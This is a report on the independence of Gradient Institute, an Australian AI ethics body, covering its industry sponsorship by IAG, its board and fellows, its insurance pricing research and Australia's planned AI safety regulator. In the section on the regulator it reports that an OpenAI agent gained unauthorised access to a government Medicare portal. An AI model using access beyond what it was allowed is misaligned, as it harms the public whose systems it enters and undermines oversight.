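In August the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the sequel on multi-agent systems as the AI Safety Institute's first publication. Gradient Institute had campaigned for a public body and then written that body's first report under a paid contract. Choosing Gradient Institute is easy to defend because few Australian organisations could have done the research, but it now has a financial interest in the growth of a body it recommended on policy grounds.

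### A regulator after the Medicare breach

The missing half of the 2023 proposal returned mostly for reasons unrelated to submissions. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese judged the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

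On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a regulator that would enforce binding standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six obligations. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce serious risks, report incidents, permit independent assessment of their models, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. The government has promised significant penalties but has not yet detailed them, and the regulator still needs legislation.

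Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Some of these commit the government only to consider a change, such as a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

Gradient Institute does not appear to have commented publicly on the regulator. Its 2023 submission suggests that it would approve, although it had imagined a single body that might both advise and enforce. The government intends to divide the work. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models and the regulator would punish companies that broke the rules. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to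 do the testing. Gradient Institute is an obvious candidate because it took part in three international AI model testing exercises in 2025.

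## Whether industry sponsorship compromises the institute's independence

Gradient Institute could take on such testing only if people trusted its judgement as well as its technical skill. It gives a reason for that trust on its homepage: "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests". Its sponsors have such interests, and a senior executive of IAG sits on the institute's board.

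Nothing on the public record suggests that IAG has changed or suppressed any of the institute's findings, and no critic appears to have publicly accused it of doing so. This is weak evidence of independence, because few outsiders examine such a small research body. The institute does not appear to have published its agreement with IAG or a policy on conflicts of interest, which outsiders would need to rule out influence. The more visible problem is that IAG has promoted its own AI systems alongside research it sponsors, once on the institute's website.

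Medicine has the best-measured evidence on whether sponsors affect findings. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often, yet they did no worse on most standard checks of method. A sponsor can therefore get favourable results from competent research, for instance by choosing what to compare its product with. These percentages do not apply to reports on AI governance, which rarely have a single result to count, but they are a good reason to look first at who chooses the questions.

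### Who chooses the subjects

A general grant, unlike project funding, leaves a research body free to choose its subjects. The institute credits IAG's grants with underpinning its independent research, which sounds like general support, but neither party has published the grants' conditions. In a statement that appears to date from early 2023, IAG wrote that it still sponsored the institute.

The only IAG contribution with a published amount went to a university project, "Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of AI". According to MINT, the Australian Research Council awarded the project a Linkage grant of A$495,000, IAG added A$350,000 and the Australian National University added A$100,000. IAG therefore supplied 37% of the total. How much of this money, if any, reached Gradient Institute is not public.

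Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the ANU, leads the project. Gradient Institute names six investigators, four of whom had positions at the institute: Tiberio Caetano as chief scientist, and Lazar, Kimberlee Weatherall and Chris Dolman as fellows. Dolman was also IAG's director of data algorithmic ethics. IAG helped pay for the study and employed one of its investigators, but the council's larger share of the funding and the university's leadership reduce IAG's influence.

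The investigators plan to produce regulatory proposals, so they could recommend rules that IAG would dislike. However, their stated aim is to realise the benefits of AI in insurance while reducing the downsides, so they assume insurers will keep using it. A consumer group with the same budget might have started by asking which uses to prohibit.

IAG has less at stake in the institute's work on frontier models and AI agents, which affects the company mainly as a user of AI. The institute's choice of work with companies is better evidence of whether sponsorship compromises its independence. None of the main projects in its report on 2025 is a public audit of a named company's system. The institute instead describes advising IAG and Commonwealth Bank, and cites a ranking, which it does not name, that placed the bank second in the world for responsible use of AI. Private advice may well improve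 a company's systems, but it does not show the public where those systems fail.

Gradient Institute has also joined the Buy Australian AI Partnership, which helps local startups work with banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. Selected startups enter an eight-week accelerator that covers responsible AI, regulation and how large companies buy technology. The institute is therefore helping startups sell AI products to industries it advises.

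### Board members and fellows

Julie Batch was IAG's chief customer officer when she announced the partnership in 2018. IAG's *Julie Batch* dates her appointment as chief executive of NRMA Insurance, one of the company's brands, to March 2021. Humantic AI's *Julie Batch*, a third-party profile from mid-2026, lists her as chief executive of Retail Insurance Australia. This is one of IAG's two Australian divisions (IAG, 2026), so she runs a large part of the sponsor's business.

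Gradient Institute lists Batch and Tony Henshaw as non-executive board members. Non-executive directors do not manage daily work, but a board normally approves strategy and budgets and can replace the chief executive. The institute's charity status does not stop IAG from funding it or an IAG executive from sitting on its board. Under Australian charity rules, directors are expected to act in the charity's interests and disclose conflicts. Batch could have a conflict whenever the board discusses insurance research or IAG's grants, and the institute has not said whether she withdraws from those discussions.

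The institute also has outside advisers. Gradient Institute's *Advisory Board* describes them as experts in computer science, philosophy, law, government and the social sciences. The team page lists several people who would have reason to object if the institute began to favour a sponsor, including Elizabeth Tydd, the Australian Information Commissioner, and Simon Longstaff, who runs the Ethics Centre. Advisers can complain or resign, but they cannot outvote the directors.

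Some fellows work for the institute's sponsors, which brings those companies closer to the research. Dimitri Semenovich is an analytics director at IAG. Dolman has since moved to Telstra, a telecommunications company that has also sponsored the institute's work. Both know how insurers build their models, which few academics do, and they work with fellows from law and philosophy who have no evident stake in IAG. The institute does not say publicly whether it pays its fellows or what happens when a fellow's research concerns their employer.

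### Access to data and review of drafts

To find out whether an insurer's prices are unfair to some group, a researcher would need individual quotes, the claims that followed and preferably the pricing model. Insurers do not normally publish these, so the researcher must ask for them, and the insurer can refuse, share only part of the data or insist on approving the results. No public document records what data IAG has given the institute, or whether the company can delay or veto publication.

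The institute has been more open about who reads its drafts. Before publishing its 2025 report on multi-agent systems, it sent drafts to staff at the UK AI Security Institute, Data61, the University of Sydney, the ANU, Commonwealth Bank, IAG, the insurer Suncorp and the New South Wales government. Three of the eight are financial companies. The institute credits the reviewers with refining the method and grounding it in real uses, but it has not published their comments or the changes that followed.

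There is little reason to think the companies softened this report. The federal industry department paid for it, and the report's main advice is that organisations should do much more testing before they deploy AI agents, which would cost the reviewers' employers money. IAG and Suncorp would have a stronger motive to tone down a report on insurance prices.

### A paper on which facts may set a price

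Gradient Institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing* summarises a paper by Dolman, Lazar, Semenovich and Caetano, three of whom have worked for IAG or its subsidiary Ambiata.

Insurance professionals often judge a rating factor by rules of thumb, such as whether it predicts claims well, whether competitors use it, and whether customers can see it or would expect it. The paper examines the principles behind these rules. It uses ideas from procedural justice, which concerns fair ways of deciding, and distributive justice, which concerns who gets the benefits and burdens, to divide "risk" into several types and develop criteria for judging each factor. It concludes that an insurer can have legitimate reasons to reject even a lawful factor that helps predict claims.

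Actuaries Digital's *Virtual Summit Shorts* (2021) reports on a framework by Fei Huang and Jed Frees that also includes such reasons, both social and economic. The social reasons favour factors that customers can control or that help to cause claims. The main economic reason is that an insurer may attract the costliest customers if it ignores an important factor.

The two kinds of reason conflict in this invented example. A car insurer has 10,000 customers. The 2,000 who rent their homes cost it an average of A$900 each a year in claims, and the 8,000 who own theirs cost an average of A$650. Before expenses and profit, the insurer could cover its claims by charging renters A$900 and owners A$650, or by charging everyone A$700.

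Suppose renters cost an insurer more only because more of them park on the street, where other cars hit theirs. Renting does not cause the damage, so charging all renters more would make a renter with a garage pay for a risk she does not pose. The insurer has good reason to ask customers where they park instead of whether they rent. Even that may not be entirely fair, since someone who cannot afford a garage has little control over where they park.

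Rejecting the factor could be expensive. If the insurer charged everyone A$700 and a rival offered owners A$650, all the owners might leave. The insurer would then collect A$700 from each renter but pay out A$900, losing A$400,000 a year in total.

The paper's conclusion therefore runs against IAG's short-term interest. Someone trying to please an insurer would more naturally have argued that an accurate price is always fair. The paper does leave insurers in charge, because the institute presents the criteria as tools for practitioners to use on their own pricing. The alternative is a legal ban, such as the one the European Court of Justice imposed in 2012 on using a customer's sex to set private insurance premiums. But an insurer might not prefer to regulate itself, since a ban would also bind its rivals and stop them from luring away the customers who are cheapest to insure.

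*Fairness and Risk*, a later philosophical paper on insurance premiums by scholars elsewhere, describes Dolman and Semenovich's 2018 work as a pioneering attempt to bring group fairness into the subject.

### Prices that depend on loyalty

Besides risk, a premium can depend on how high a price a customer will tolerate before leaving. ASIC (2023), Australia's corporate and financial regulator, has taken two IAG subsidiaries to court over this. It alleges that they used an algorithm to estimate how likely each home insurance customer was to renew at different prices, and gave larger relative increases to those more likely to stay. The companies then applied the loyalty discounts they had promised. If an insurer raises a A$1,000 premium by 10% and then takes 10% off, the customer pays A$990 and saves A$10, not A$100.

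The case covers more than a million renewals between 2017 and 2022, and the allegations remain unproven. The hearing on liability ended on 1 May 2026, and the judge had not ruled by the end of August.

In a separate case, the Federal Court did penalise one of the subsidiaries, for failing to give more than 600,000 customers the full discounts it had promised, according to ASIC's *23-179MR IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023). By August 2023, general insurers across the industry were repaying over A$815 million to more than 5.6 million customers for pricing failures reported since 2018, or about A$146 each. Neither court case involves Gradient Institute, but they show how much money can depend on the design of a pricing system, and so how much the public could gain from pricing research that insurers do not control.

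### How IAG has used the institute's work

In 2021 Gradient Institute and a consultancy, Ethical AI Advisory, launched the Australian Responsible AI Index, sponsored by IAG and Telstra. The index covered 416 organisations and rated only 8% as "maturing" in their responsible use of AI, with 38% "developing", 34% "initiating" and 20% "planning". The average score was 62 out of 100. Simpson-Young recommended training for engineers, data scientists, executives and boards. The institute sells such training, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, separate from any interest IAG had.

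IAG announced these results in a press release that also praised its own AI system, which identifies written-off cars. IAG gave no index score for itself, but a reader could easily conclude that it was among the 8%. Insurance News' *New Responsible AI Index backed by IAG* then included both the results and the description of IAG's system.

The system does seem cautious. Dolman, Sakai and You (2021), in *Predictive Total Loss*, explain that customers used to wait a long time to learn whether their car was worth repairing. IAG's model combines policy details with the customer's claim report, including a written description of the accident, in which it gives unusual words more weight than common ones. Given one car that turned out to be a write-off and one that did not, it scores the write-off higher about 94% of the time.

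If the model's score reaches 0.85 out of 1, IAG texts the customer a warning that the car may be a write-off. A person still makes the decision. The team set the threshold high because it considered a false warning worse than a missed one, and about nine in ten warnings are correct. In a randomised trial with a sample of 200, the warnings raised a standard measure of customers' willingness to recommend IAG by about 10 points. Around 5,000 people had received a warning when the team wrote its paper, so roughly 500 of them probably received a false one. The team reported no significant complaints about this. It also looked for uneven effects on vulnerable groups and found no material concern, but published no figures.

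IAG's press release was less careful than its staff's account. It credited AI with cutting claims processing from over three weeks to a few days. The project team put the earlier average at about 15 days, though the two figures may measure different things. The team also attributed much of the faster settlement to other changes, such as online forms and automatic payments. In assessing the system's ethics, the team was judging its own employer's work. Dolman, the paper's lead author, has been a fellow of Gradient Institute, but the paper mentions no independent test by the institute.

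When the second edition of the index appeared, Gradient Institute published a statement from IAG on its own website. By then the system had messaged about 20,000 customers. IAG also described software that changes web pages and default options while a customer gets an insurance quote, and wrote that this improves the customer's experience and supports the company's growth. Those goals can conflict, because a default that adds extra cover raises sales whether or not the customer needs it. An independent institute would be well placed to ask how IAG chooses its defaults, but Gradient Institute published its sponsor's assurances without assessing them. The episode does not cast doubt on the institute's research, but it does not fit the claim that the institute answers only to a mission.

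### Government and Google as sponsors

The institute's other large funders, including the federal industry department, have interests too. Gradient Institute was still pressing its case on frontier models in its September 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, soon after it completed a paid project for the department. That is a better sign of independence than its 2023 criticism of the department's approach to AI regulation, which came before most of the department's contracts and so cannot show that the institute would be as blunt today.

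Google's position is more awkward, because it builds frontier models and its philanthropic arm, Google.org, pays for the institute's educational work. During 2025 the institute's staff joined two working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers companies such as Google. In its report, the institute described its staff's contributions to such standards and codes as independent of commercial agendas. It disclosed the Google.org grant elsewhere in the report, but not in that section. The grant paid for teaching nonprofits, not for work on the code. The institute had begun calling for an expert body to oversee frontier models about a year before it received Google's money, and it kept doing so afterwards.
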